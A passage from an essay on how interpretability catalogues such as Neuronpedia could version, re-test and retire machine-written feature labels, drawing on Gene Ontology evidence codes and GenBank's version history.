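| Steered | Someone changed the feature and measured the output | IMP, mutant phenotype |
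| Carried | It came from a matching feature in another dictionary | ISO, sequence orthology |

A label can have more than one code, and earning "Fired" doesn't imply that it would also earn "Steered".

The rule for carrying, re-testing or retiring a label depends on what has changed:

| What changed | The feature's ID | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
| The wording or the default | Keep it | Add a numbered label or log the new default, and leave the old label readable |
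| The sample text | Keep it | Re-test the label on the new examples |
| The software | Keep it | Compare activations on saved examples, and re-test the label if they differ |
| The SAE's weights | Assign a new one | Carry the label over only if the features match and the label passes a new test |
| The language model | Assign a new one | Do the same, using text the new model will actually handle |
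| Nothing, but a test shows the label is wrong | Keep it | Mark it obsolete, give the reason and suggest a replacement |

Some old labels will have no exact replacement. When the base64 feature split into three, for example, none of the new features fit the label "base64 text". The old record could list all three as features to consider, which would help readers find them without mislabelling any of them.

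### Could catalogues just regenerate labels?

Many people would find this scheme excessive because machine labels cost so little. At the 2024 prices that Paulo and colleagues reported, labelling all 1.6 million features in the refreshed dictionaries would cost about $320. Explainers keep improving, and a visitor can request another label with one click. If the weights and examples are still available, there seems to be little reason to save an old label.

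The Gene Ontology's own practice gives this view some support. Its *Annotation Rule Engine (Archived)* includes the check "All IEAs over a year old are removed", and its *gorule report* includes a similar one. Biologists have therefore treated these unreviewed annotations (IEAs) as something to regenerate regularly, while keeping a 2003 annotation based on an experiment.

That policy is right for readers browsing a catalogue to learn what a feature does. They should get the best current label without having to sort through old ones. Regenerating labels also avoids carrying an old description into a new dictionary, where it may no longer fit.

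Regenerating a label doesn't help someone checking a paper, because the new label doesn't show what the old one was. The original explainer may no longer be available, and a different one may produce a different label, as happened with feature 12494. The button for requesting a new label offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet in April 2025 and Claude Haiku 4.5 a year later. Regeneration also can't reproduce an old label search, because the results depended on the wording of thousands of labels at the time.

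Bulk runs also go wrong, and a history makes the errors easier to fix. On Neuronpedia's page for np_acts-logits-general, the label for one Gemma 3 27B transcoder feature is hundreds of words of the explainer's working. It repeats the instruction to use 3 to 20 words, then breaks off. Another feature's label is just "M". If each label had a batch number, staff could find every label from the faulty run, withdraw them and restore the previous defaults, instead of looking for bad labels one by one.

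Keeping the old wording would take very little storage. Neuronpedia had 50 million labels in March 2025, and storing one older version of 100 characters for each would take about 5 gigabytes, or roughly 0.1% of the site's data at the time. Staff time is a more serious constraint. Decode is small, and Lin wrote that the database's structure had been "changing significantly from week to week" before the code became public. A full record for every label would probably be a poor use of that time. A date and a batch number would solve most of the problem for machine labels, and the evidence codes could be added once someone cites a label or uses it in a safety test.

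Researchers can preserve the labels they use without waiting for Neuronpedia to add any of this. Anyone citing a feature can save its data through the API on the day they use it, or download an attribution graph with its labels, and publish the file with the paper. For a label search, a dated copy of the bulk export can serve the same purpose.

GenBank's history suggests that it is better to start numbering label versions soon. When GenBank introduced version numbers in February 1999, every sequence in the database became version 1, including those that had already changed. One record, U46667, had received a new sequence in June 1998, and the original never got a version number. If Neuronpedia numbered its labels today, it could recover some of their order from old exports and saved pages, but it would have lost any label deleted before the first export.
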